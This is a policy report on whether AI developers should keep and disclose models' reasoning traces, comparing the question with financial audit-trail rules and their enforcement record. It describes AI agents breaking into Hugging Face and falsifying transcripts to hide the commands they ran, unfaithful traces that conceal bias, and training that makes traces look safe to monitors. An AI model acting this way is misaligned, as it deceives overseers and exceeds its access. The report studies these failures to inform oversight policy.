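# Should AI developers be required to keep and disclose their models' reasoning traces?

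## What a reasoning trace is and what a duty to keep and show it would cover

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that an AI language model writes out before it answers or acts. It may contain a plan, a calculation, a false start, and sometimes a frank statement that the developer would not want in the answer. Since 2024 the leading AI companies have trained models to write long traces, and safety researchers inside and outside those companies read them to find out what a model was doing.

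A law could impose two kinds of duty. A retention duty would require a company to keep its reasoning traces unaltered for a set period. A disclosure duty would require it to show them to a regulator on request, an approved auditor, a person affected by the decision, or the public. Financial firms already have both kinds of duty for their orders, trades and business messages, so finance is the obvious place to look for experience with them.

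### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, describes how a reasoning model first writes its steps to a scratch pad, and that text goes back through the whole network as input for the next step, until the model reaches its answer. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) defines the trace as whatever the model produces before it commits to a final answer. In the models studied in that paper, a pair of markers encloses the trace, so software can cut it out and store it separately. An agent, which is a model that can use tools to act as well as answer, may write new reasoning before every action, and a long job can take thousands of steps.

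Developers train these models mainly by rewarding the final result. In the simplest version of this method, they don't reward or penalize the text the model writes before it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a trace can therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Their examples include "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

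Korbak and colleagues also argue that a model must write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. What a late layer computes can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack has room for must therefore use the written trace as working memory, much as a person doing long division jots down the remainders. Korbak and colleagues add that humans can by default understand the trace. That claim depends instead on the fact that models learn from human writing and tend to keep using words as people do.

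*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts numbers on the working-memory argument. It treats the network as a circuit and counts the longest chain of simple operations that passes through no point a human could read. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound on that chain is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the text adds 20 steps to the bound, which reaches 11,662 at the model's maximum length. With recurrent layers, which carry a hidden state from each token to the next, the chain can instead grow in proportion to *T*. If the model also has a lasting memory that nobody can read, the chain has no upper bound.

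So the argument holds for only one family of designs, and developers can use others. In September 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used looped layers, which process the same token several times before the model writes anything. Kahn found that safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His full statement, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, also called trace monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" for reasons unrelated to architecture. The same piece quotes Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, who objected that a limit on depth gives real assurance only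 if it is very low.

Looped models still write a trace, as Sebastian Raschka pointed out, although some press accounts implied otherwise. A model that computes more per token may, however, need to write fewer tokens. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) want developers to report a figure for this depth, which an assessor could calculate from a model's design before training starts. The figure is defined so that ordinary later training does not change it, even training that makes the trace unreadable. A legal requirement to keep traces would not by itself make developers continue to build models that write informative ones.

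### What a reader can and cannot take from it

Korbak and colleagues claim only that some of a model's reasoning must appear in the trace when the task is hard, so the trace may show the harmless part and omit the incriminating part. On an easy task the model does not need to write out its reasoning, and does so only because of a tendency that training can change. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak suggested that critics overstate the unreliability of traces because they test models on tasks where the writing is "just performative". That is a fair defence of traces as a safeguard against elaborate sabotage. It is a weaker defence of traces for consumer protection, because many of the decisions a law would cover are probably easy tasks, such as comparing an applicant's debts with a limit, which do not require long serial reasoning.

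This report distinguishes three properties of a reasoning trace. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Legibility is how well a person can follow it. Monitorability is how well someone reading it can predict or detect the model's conduct.

A trace can have one of these qualities and lack another. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a jury of three AI judges was given some computer code, a model's reasoning about its security flaws, the model's answer and a reference answer. In one case the model argued fluently that embedded null characters would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it because the code's functions all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen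 as described. The jury failed as a monitor even though the trace was legible. In a different test by the same group, an AI monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a misleading appeal to authority had changed the answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success gave no evidence that the traces were faithful.

### Four records of one declined loan

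Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to handle applications. The agent reads an application, calls a credit-data tool, gets a score and a list of debts, and declines the loan. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The applicant complains, and an inspector wants to know why the agent declined the loan. Four different records might exist.

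An event log is a time-stamped record of what the system received, did and returned, without its reasoning. Here it would hold the application, the query to the credit tool, the tool's reply and the refusal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing complete inputs and outputs by default for the model and every other component, along with timestamps and an identifier for the model. But the word "trace" is sometimes used for something closer to an event log. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. In a CBS News interview, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), he called for the release of "agent traces" after such attacks, by which he meant what the engineers asked and what steps the agents took. A statute that used his phrase might not cover the reasoning.

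The raw trace is the text the model wrote before it declined the application. It might read, "Debts are 44% of income, above the limit. The income figure could be monthly rather than annual. Assume annual. Decline."

A trace summary is a shortened or rewritten trace that a company shows instead of the original. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hedges, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. In the loan case, the summary could easily omit the guess about monthly income, which is the line the applicant most needs.

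Explanations can also be written after the decision, as in a refusal letter. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows that such reasons can be only loosely tied to the facts. It tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications with identical finances but different neighbourhoods. The models chose their reasons for refusal from the nine standard codes that US lenders use to report denials. When a model refused both applications in a pair, it generally gave more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, even if its refusal rates for the two groups barely differed. Extra reasons give an applicant more to fix before applying again, though lenders' own systems may behave better than these 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

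| Inspector's question | Event log | Raw trace | Trace summary | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Yes, if the log is genuine | Only as the model described it | In outline | The outcome |
| Which inputs were used? | Those the system received | Those the model wrote about | Some of those | Those the letter mentions |
| What reasons did the model write? | No | Yes | In altered form | No, it gives fresh ones |
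| Were those the real reasons? | No, but it holds the inputs for a rerun | No, but it supplies the reasons to test | No | No |

Even the top left cell of the table holds only under its condition, because transcripts can contain false entries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal OpenAI test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it reported that some agents had worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such false entries, all small in scale.

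For the bottom row, the inspector would have to experiment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment with a model acting as a loan officer. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and the model approved one and rejected the other. Neither trace gave religion as a reason. In the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debt ratio as an insurmountable problem; in the approval, it reasoned that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. An inspector with only the rejected file would have found a coherent argument about debt. To run the experiment, the inspector would need the full inputs and a working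 copy of the same model version, and a duty that covered only traces would secure neither.

### The choices inside a duty

A requirement to keep and disclose reasoning traces would have to specify what to keep, for how long, who keeps it, who may see it, and what consequences the contents can have.

What to keep depends on the stage of a model's life as well as the kind of record. During training a model writes vast numbers of traces, many of them from versions nobody will ever use, and these could help show what the developer was rewarding. Internal testing produces traces from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Others come from the developer's own staff using a model, perhaps long before release, and from public use, as in the lender's case. A duty limited to public use would have missed the Hugging Face attack, although Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington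 think tank, told Kahn that reading the traces was one of the only ways to piece that incident together. The EU's duty to report serious incidents has a similar limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this duty applies once a model is on the market, whereas OpenAI attributed most of the intrusion to a research model that it had never released.

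*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observes that delayed and diffuse harms may call for long retention. Discrimination in lending, for example, may show only across thousands of files. The alternative is to wait until something goes wrong and then order a company to save what it has, which is too late for anything it has already deleted. Fifteen state attorneys general took this approach in a letter to OpenAI that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published in August. They demanded that the company preserve all materials relating to the July intrusion and warned of court sanctions if it did not.

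It matters who must keep the record, because the lender may not have the raw trace. If a developer gives its customers only a summary, a duty on the lender covers the event log, the summary and the refusal letter, but not the raw trace, which stays with the developer or is lost.

Access to traces also varies in degree. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and read unredacted material, including about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased other passages. The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

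A regulator could treat a troubling trace as a reason to investigate further, as evidence to weigh with other evidence, or as an offence in itself.

### Accountability or clean-looking traces

Supporters of a duty can argue that it makes developers answerable. A company that must keep its traces cannot quietly discard them after an accident, and investigators get a record of the model's reasoning, which no event log contains. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it shows in any action. Developers and lenders who expect an inspection may also check their systems sooner.

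The rival claim is that the duty would reward traces that merely look clean. Korbak and colleagues considered having developers show traces to users but declined to recommend for or against it, because exposure could push developers to train the reasoning to "look safe" to avoid legal and reputational trouble. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), also refrains from recommending public disclosure. The Forum is an industry body, and AI developers have an interest in the answer, but the mechanism it describes can be assessed on its merits. The danger is called training pressure on traces, meaning any reward or penalty in training that depends, directly or indirectly, on the trace's content. If regulators fined lenders whenever a trace mentioned an applicant's postcode, the developer could train the model until postcodes vanished from the text. The postcode might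 still affect decisions, and the inspector would be less able to detect it than before the law.

Both warnings are about showing traces to users or the public. They don't cover a sealed archive that a regulator opens only after harm has occurred, and where developers aren't penalized for unflattering sentences. A developer would gain less from cleaning up traces in such an archive, though it would still have some reason to do so if it expected them to be used in court.

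## What financial rules make firms record, and who may inspect it

Brokers in the United States must already keep records that regulators can inspect but the public cannot. The rule dates from 1948, and inspectors today can ask to see the records before any harm has occurred. Related rules cover stock exchanges, European trading firms, lenders and credit rating agencies. The texts of these rules show what regulators demand, but not whether firms comply or whether the records have ever helped to catch anyone.

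### Order tickets and the message archive

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets brokers' record-keeping duties in two rules. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them, and who may inspect them.

*Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (Rule 17a-3 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations) requires a broker to write a memorandum for every order to buy or sell a security, even if no trade follows. The memorandum must include the terms of the order and of any change or cancellation, the account, the times the broker received the order and sent it on, and the price at which it traded. It must also name the employee responsible for the account and anyone else who took the order. If the broker placed the order at its own discretion, the memorandum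 must mark the order as discretionary, but it does not have to give the reason for the choice.

The companion rule, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, requires brokers to keep order memoranda for three years and their daily lists of trades for six. They must also keep, for three years, every communication they send or receive that relates to their business, including internal memoranda. No rule obliges a trader to explain a purchase to a colleague, but if the trader does so in writing, the firm must save the message, and the SEC has fined many firms that failed to. Of all financial record-keeping duties, the duty to keep communications most resembles a retention duty for reasoning traces, because it covers text written to get work done, whatever the text says.

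Rule 17a-4 gives brokers two ways to protect electronic records from alteration. They can store records in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase, or they can use an ordinary system that logs every change and deletion. The log must include the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and the system must keep enough information to rebuild the original record. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) explains that the agency added the logging option to catch up with two decades of change in record-keeping technology. Under either option, the system must check automatically that it is storing records completely and accurately. It must also have a backup or equivalent redundancy, and export files that both people and computers can read.

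SEC staff, state securities regulators and the self-regulatory organisations to which the broker belongs may ask for these records at any time, without a subpoena, complaint or suspicion. A self-regulatory organisation is an exchange or industry body that polices its own members under SEC supervision. The broker must be ready to produce the records immediately. The rule does not give customers or the public a right to inspect them.

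The brokers' rule also covers records that an outside company stores. That company must generally give the SEC a written undertaking that the records belong to the broker and that it will hand them over or give inspectors access. The broker remains responsible for the records whatever its contract says. A lender has the same problem when its AI developer keeps the raw traces. A similar undertaking from the developer could solve only part of it, because the brokers' rule assumes that the broker owns the records, and a developer may well regard the raw traces as its own.

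The other provision covers reports that brokers run to look for unusual activity in customer accounts. A broker may regenerate such a report on request instead of storing it. If the software has since changed too much to reproduce the report, the broker must hand over the parameters it used at the time. The equivalent disclosure for an AI decision would be much larger, because the inspector would need the model itself.

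### Following one order

A broker's files show only what that broker did, but large orders are often split among several firms and exchanges. In 2012 the SEC therefore adopted Rule 613, which created the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in US shares and listed options. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the exchanges, FINRA (the brokers' self-regulatory body), and the members of both report to this database.

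Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares at no more than $20 each. The broker logs the order and gives it an identifier. It sends an order for 600 shares to an exchange and one for 400 to a second broker, and reports both routes. The exchange reports receiving its order and then executing it. The second broker reports receiving the order for 400. The customer then cancels that part, and the second broker reports the cancellation.

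Companies file these reports separately and may not know of one another's roles. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, links the reports in a "daisy chain". It matches the identifier on each report to the identifier on the next, then assigns one code to the whole chain. A regulator who finds the 400 cancelled shares can then trace them back to the original order and across to the 600 that traded.

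Firms must report by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the trade, and FINRA CAT returns the first errors by noon. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms must correct their mistakes by 8 a.m. on the third day, and regulators get the corrected, linked version by the sixth. Recording events in the right order also requires accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that a rule under consideration would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and to save their synchronisation logs for three years.

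SEC staff and the self-regulatory organisations can search the database without asking the broker, but they do not see who the customer is. In January 2026 the SEC approved removing names, addresses and other customer details, leaving a code that links each customer's trades across brokers. A regulator who wants the name behind the code has to request it from a firm. The operators may now delete most data after three years, and the quotes of options market makers (dealers who continuously offer to buy and sell) after six months. The public has no access to the database but can follow prices and completed trades through separate market data feeds.

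In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail database. A new Rule 17a-26 would replace Rule 613, and firms would send substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a body it chooses (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Comments are due by 25 January 2027 (Legis1), so Rule 613 still governs for now.

To get customers' names, regulators use an older system, the "blue sheets". These began as blue paper questionnaires that regulators sent to brokers to find out who had been trading a particular stock. The industry moved to an electronic format in the late 1980s, and the SEC wrote it into Rule 17a-25 in 2001. A broker's reply gives the security, date, price, quantity and account. For customer trades, it also gives the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. Rule 17a-25 sets no storage period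 of its own, and brokers answer from the files that Rule 17a-4 already requires them to keep.

Blue sheets cover only executed trades, so in the example above a regulator would learn about the 600 shares but not the other 400. That gap matters most in cases of spoofing, in which a trader places orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others about supply or demand. The deceptive orders never trade, so blue sheets omit them. An investigator can see them in the CAT and can infer the trader's intention, even without a written record of it, from a pattern of large orders that are cancelled whenever a small order on the other side is executed.

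Before the CAT, regulators tried to assemble such a picture from separate databases. The SEC calls that work cumbersome and prone to error, partly because the databases often lacked a shared field on which to match records. Records of AI agents can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they built to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the system's logs of tool use could not be traced to the decisions they belonged to. This is only one case, reported by consultants writing about their own project. But a rule that specified which AI records to keep and did not require a common identifier would probably produce many logs with the same problem.

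### Europe's rules on trading algorithms

EU law gives regulators access to more information about the trading system itself. Article 17 of MiFID II, the directive that governs investment firms and trading venues, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its national regulator. The regulator may then require the firm to describe, regularly or on a particular occasion, its trading strategies, the limits on the system, its main risk controls and the details of its testing. The regulator may also request further information at any time.

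Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also store a chronological record of every order they place, including cancellations, executions and quotations, and give it to the regulator on request. A technical standard, RTS 6, sets the record's format and requires firms to keep it for five years from when the order was submitted. RTS 6 also requires every algorithmic trading firm to record the date and nature of any material change to its software, who made the change and who approved it. Once a year, the firm must assess its systems in a validation report that senior management approves. A separate standard requires transaction reports to include an identifier for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the firm must assign a distinct identifier to each set of code or trading strategy.

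So a European inspector can find out which algorithm made a trade, what its operators meant it to do, and whether anyone had recently altered it. The description of its strategy explains why the designers built the system as they did. To learn why the algorithm made a particular trade, the inspector has to work it out from the market data and the code, or ask. That may be enough for a conventional trading program, since the same code should do the same thing again when given the same data. A language model's strategy is harder to describe, because its developer did not write it line by line and may not know what it is.

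### The rules that ask for reasons

In lending, US law does require reasons for individual decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or scored too low. As Guda and colleagues set out, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, issued a circular that applied this standard to AI. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, but neither the withdrawal nor the 2026 amendments to the regulation changed the standard.

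This is an unusually direct demand for faithfulness, but it covers little information. The official commentary on Regulation B says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It also suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. In the earlier loan example, the agent declined the application because of the applicant's debts, after guessing that an unclear income figure was annual. The regulation's sample form lists "excessive obligations in relation to income" as a reason. A letter with that phrase would name the factor the agent actually considered but would not mention the guess. An applicant who knew the true figures might suspect a mistake, but probably not if they trusted the lender.

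Regulation B separately requires a lender to keep the application, the notice, the statement of reasons and any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application" for 25 months after notifying a consumer of the decision, or generally 12 months for business credit. A lawyer might argue that this includes a reasoning trace, because the model uses the trace to evaluate the application. But the commentary allows a lender with a computerised system to keep only the information it entered into the system, which suggests that the drafters, who wrote long before any lender had a model that reasons in prose, had inputs in mind.

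The retention period is also short. A rejected applicant has five years to sue under the Act, but a lender may lawfully discard the file before that time runs out, unless it knows that an agency is investigating it or has begun proceedings. Federal regulators can inspect the records when they examine or investigate a lender. The applicant receives the reasons for the denial but not the file. For many mortgages, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act also requires lenders to report each application, and the published data include coded reasons for denial.

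Rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, have to record their reasons only when they disagree with a model. This requirement, in SEC Rule 17g-2, applies when an SEC-registered agency relies substantially on a quantitative model to rate an asset-backed security, an investment that pays out from a pool of loans such as mortgages. When the model implies a rating of AA and the agency issues AAA, for example, the agency must record its rationale if the difference is material. The SEC adopted the requirement in 2009, after its staff examined the largest agencies following the mortgage crisis and found undocumented adjustments to model results.

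The agency keeps this record for three years, along with the analysts' names, the working papers behind the rating and related messages, and gives them to the SEC promptly on request. It must publish a form with each rating that sets out the main assumptions and limits, but it does not have to publish the file. The rule offers a precedent for recording when humans override AI. Under a similar rule, a loan officer who approved an applicant the agent had declined would have to write down why, but an officer who accepted the agent's answer would not have to record anything, even if the agent's reasoning was odd.

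US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, which tells banks how to document and test the models they rely on, might have filled some of this gap. But Guda and colleagues point out that the April 2026 revision expressly excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that these models are new and changing fast, and leaves them to each bank's general risk management.

| Rules | What the record holds | Retention | Who holds it | Who may inspect, and when | Public access |
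|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broker records (17a-3, 17a-4) | Orders, trades, accounts, business messages | Mostly three or six years | Broker | SEC, self-regulatory organisations and state regulators, on request | None |
| CAT | Each step of an order, with a customer code | Three years for most data | Central database | SEC and self-regulatory organisations, by direct search | None |
| Blue sheets (17a-25) | Executed trades, with customer's identity | No separate period | Broker | SEC and self-regulatory organisations, on request | None |
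| EU algorithmic trading (MiFID II, RTS 6) | Software changes and controls; for high-frequency firms, all orders | Five years for order records | Trading firm | National regulator, routinely or on request | None |
| Regulation B | Application, information used, reasons for refusal | 25 months for consumers | Lender | Federal regulators, in an examination or investigation; applicant gets the reasons | Coded reasons for many mortgages |
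| Rule 17g-2 | Analysts, working papers, messages, reasons for departing from a model | Three years | Rating agency | SEC, on request | None for the file |

### The fight over source code

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures and other derivatives markets, proposed a set of rules called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Among other things, the rules would have required certain trading firms to keep a repository of the source code they used in live trading, along with its history of changes. Because the proposal treated this code like any other business record, CFTC staff and the Department of Justice could have inspected it on request, without a subpoena.

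The case for the proposal was that if a faulty program disrupts a market, investigators need to see the version that was running, and a firm that has overwritten it cannot show them. The agency could already ask for a firm's orders and messages, so its staff saw the code as one more record that explains how a trade happened.

Trading firms objected fiercely, and so did J. Christopher Giancarlo, then one of the CFTC's commissioners. Their main complaint was that source code, unlike a list of past trades, reveals what a firm will do next, so anyone who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. They doubted that the government could keep the code safe, and the theft of millions of federal personnel files, disclosed earlier in 2015, made that doubt hard to dismiss. They also defended the subpoena, which requires an agency to open a formal investigation and lets the firm contest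 or narrow the demand in court. The CFTC could already get source code by subpoena, so critics asked what it would gain apart from convenience.

In November 2016 the CFTC revised its proposal to restrict its staff's access to the records. Firms would still have to keep the code, the record of changes and the system's activity logs for five years, but staff could see them only with a subpoena or through a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve by vote. Giancarlo voted against this version as well, arguing that a special call still bypassed the protections of a subpoena. He became chairman in 2017, and the proposal went no further. The CFTC formally withdrew it in June 2020 and later that year adopted a short set of principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading.

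The objectors mostly opposed access to the code, not the requirement to store it. A rule that made firms preserve their code and required a subpoena to read it might have survived, though nobody tested that narrower version and the wider package had other opponents. AI developers can make the same argument about secrets, since a competitor with enough raw traces could learn a good deal about how a model solves problems. The argument is weaker when an inspector reads a single trace to investigate one complaint. The trace from a declined loan shows how the agent handled one application, which makes it much closer to an order ticket than to a trading firm's entire code.

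### How far the precedent goes

If the brokers' rules applied to the lending agent, the lender would have to keep a protected event log, and an inspector could ask for it on any working day. European trading rules would add records of the agent's limits, its tests and the date of its last material change. Regulation B already requires the refusal letter. With all of this, an inspector could tell that the lender refused an applicant with a certain income and certain debts, and might well notice that the income looked odd. But none of these rules clearly requires anyone to keep the line in which the agent wrote that the income figure could be monthly.

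Financial rules therefore give good support to a duty to keep event logs in a form that exposes tampering, and to let regulators inspect them without first having to prove that something went wrong. They give less support to a duty to keep reasons. Where the law requires reasons, it generally requires a short statement that the firm making the decision writes for the file or for the customer. The message archive is the exception, and supporters of a duty to retain traces should probably cite it more than the CAT, because the CAT contains no reasoning.

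A financial record is trustworthy largely because somebody else holds a matching one. When a broker reports that it sent 600 shares to an exchange, the exchange reports whether they arrived, so a false entry by either leaves two reports that don't match. A message usually has a recipient too, but a reasoning trace has no counterparty. An inspector can compare an agent's event log with the credit bureau's own log, but has no second record for checking the sentence "assume annual" in the agent's trace. Storing the trace in a format that nobody can erase proves only that nobody changed it afterwards.

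Financial rules offer almost no precedent for making firms publish the reasoning they record. The public mortgage data come nearest, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withholds the field where lenders can explain a refusal in their own words, partly to protect applicants' privacy. Anyone can look up that a bank refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, but the loan officer's written explanation is available to regulators and not to the public.

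## Whether financial audit trails have helped enforcement

US regulators have caught people with the help of the Consolidated Audit Trail, but there is little public evidence on whether they would have caught the same people without it. Saved messages have been better than trading data at showing why someone acted, although courts have sometimes found even very frank messages insufficient.

### The crash that led to the CAT

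On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, puts the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion. Some stocks fell to $1 a share while others traded above $100,000.

The SEC and the CFTC published their full account of this "Flash Crash" on 30 September, almost five months later. Orders had gone to many exchanges and private trading venues, and staff had to collect and match each one's records. When the SEC adopted the CAT rule in 2012, it judged that the existing data had still been insufficient "to accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" the order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell waiting at each moment. FINRA (2026) cites that finding in a letter supporting a consolidated trail.

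Building the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took far longer than investigating the 2010 flash crash. According to the SEC, the agency proposed the CAT 20 days after the crash, but the exchanges and FINRA did not report it fully in place until July 2024.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that wants to abolish the CAT, argues that the Flash Crash undermines the case for it. Regulators reconstructed the event with the data they had, and in April 2015 the Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it. Both points are true, but they support the old system less than Cato suggests. The charge came five years after the crash. The 2010 report did not mention Sarao, and the CFTC began to look at his orders only after an outside trader pointed them out.

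The same facts also weaken the case for the CAT, however, because it does not cover futures. The 2010 report traced the start of the crash to a mutual fund company's automated sale of stock index futures, and Sarao traded those futures too. If the CAT had existed in 2010, it would have helped investigators follow the panic through the stock market, but it would not have contained the orders that the authorities blamed.

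The CAT saves time in share trading cases. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) notes that data from FINRA's earlier audit trail were not available until the eighth day after a trade. CAT data arrive corrected and linked on the sixth. That two-day gain is modest, but regulators also had to combine the older data with other sources, which was the slow part. After a major event, they can order an early linked version of a day's CAT data, which generally takes about 14 hours to produce and costs an estimated $8,000 to $12,000.

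### Three cases the SEC credits to the CAT

Better Markets names three cases in which the SEC publicly credited CAT data. In the largest, from December 2022, the SEC charged Lawrence Billimek, an employee of a big asset manager, and Alan Williams, who had worked at several financial firms. It alleged that Billimek told Williams about the asset manager's large trades before they happened, and that Williams traded the same securities first and closed his positions after the asset manager's orders had moved the price, a practice known as front-running. The SEC estimated the illegal profits to be at least $47 million.

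The CAT let staff compare the timing of Williams's trades with that of the employer's orders. If Williams traded first often enough, coincidence stops being a plausible explanation. But a trading record cannot show that Billimek told Williams anything. Investigators need phone records, messages or a witness to show that, along with proof that Billimek knew about the orders in advance.

In December 2024 the SEC charged Zachary Stevenson with spoofing that had earned over $380,000. Stevenson would take a position in a thinly traded security and, minutes later, place other orders without intending to execute them, which pushed the price in a favourable direction. Stevenson then closed the position at a profit and cancelled the other orders.

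The CAT probably contributed more here than in the other two cases. The older blue sheets would have left out the cancelled orders, and Stevenson sometimes used accounts at different brokers, so no single broker could see all the trading. Stevenson also repeatedly took a position, placed a large order, exited the position and cancelled the order, and that pattern is evidence of intent.

Stevenson also used accounts in other people's names, and the CAT alone cannot show that one person controlled them. Its customer codes come from taxpayer numbers, so an account in a friend's name carries the friend's code. An investigator needs other evidence, such as account papers, bank transfers or login records, to prove who controlled the account.

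The third case involved insider trading. Justin Chen and Jun Zhen worked for a company that helped clients prepare public filings, which gave them early access to information about mergers and earnings. The SEC alleged in August 2025 that they had traded on such information at least 13 times and made over $2 million. The CAT's contribution is least clear in this case. Insider traders complete their trades, so blue sheets would have listed these purchases, and the SEC brought many insider trading cases before the CAT existed. The decisive evidence in such cases is usually what the trader knew, which comes from the employer's files.

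In the first two announcements, the SEC said its staff used the CAT "to uncover" the trading or the scheme. In the third, it said they used the CAT "to analyze" suspicious trading, which they could have learned about from a tip. Better Markets goes further than any of the three announcements, asserting that the SEC could not have uncovered the misconduct without the CAT.

### Nobody has a comparison

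FINRA uses the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to look for spoofing, insider trading, front-running and manipulation that spans several products, and to check that brokers get customers a good price. It also uses the data to decide which parts of a firm to examine, so it can request less information from the firm. FINRA can compare the CAT with the previous system, the Order Audit Trail System, because it ran that system. The older system received orders from FINRA's members but had no exchange activity or options data, so FINRA had to get the missing records from each exchange and convert them to a common format.

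FINRA concludes from this experience that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened the detection of fraud", but it does not quantify the improvement. FINRA also has a stake in the answer, because its subsidiary runs the database and the revised 2025 budget set aside about $54 million for the operator's fees and expenses. FINRA's letter states that it does not speak for the subsidiary.

Neither Better Markets nor Cato cites a study of whether the CAT increases detection or deters misconduct, although either would have had good reason to cite one. Better Markets instead compares the CAT's costs with losses from fraud. It multiplies the 202 securities and investment fraud cases that federal courts sentenced in 2025 by the median loss of about $3.7 million and gets more than $750 million. That total shows that fraud is expensive, but not how much of it the CAT could have detected. Many investment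 frauds, such as Ponzi schemes, need not involve stock market orders.

The three cases are also a selective sample, because agencies announce the investigations that succeed and rarely describe the searches that found nothing or the schemes they missed. Together, the three schemes made at least $49 million, about a fifth of the CAT's original budget for 2025. That comparison is not a fair measure of the CAT's value, since the SEC may have used it in many cases without saying so, and fear of detection may have prevented other schemes.

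A proper test would compare similar markets with and without the CAT. This was briefly possible because the SEC let brokers start reporting in five phases from 2020, and some requirements for shares and options took effect at different times. A researcher could have checked whether detection improved first in the markets where reporting began first, though the pandemic trading boom would have complicated the comparison. FINRA retired its old system in September 2021, so regulators can no longer run the two side by side.

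The closest evidence comes from other countries and predates the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). *Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015) compared 22 stock exchanges between 2003 and 2011. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had fewer suspected cases of insider trading, but the profit per suspected case was higher. Perhaps surveillance deters small offenders but not ambitious ones. The study combined rules with surveillance, so it cannot isolate the effect of keeping better records.

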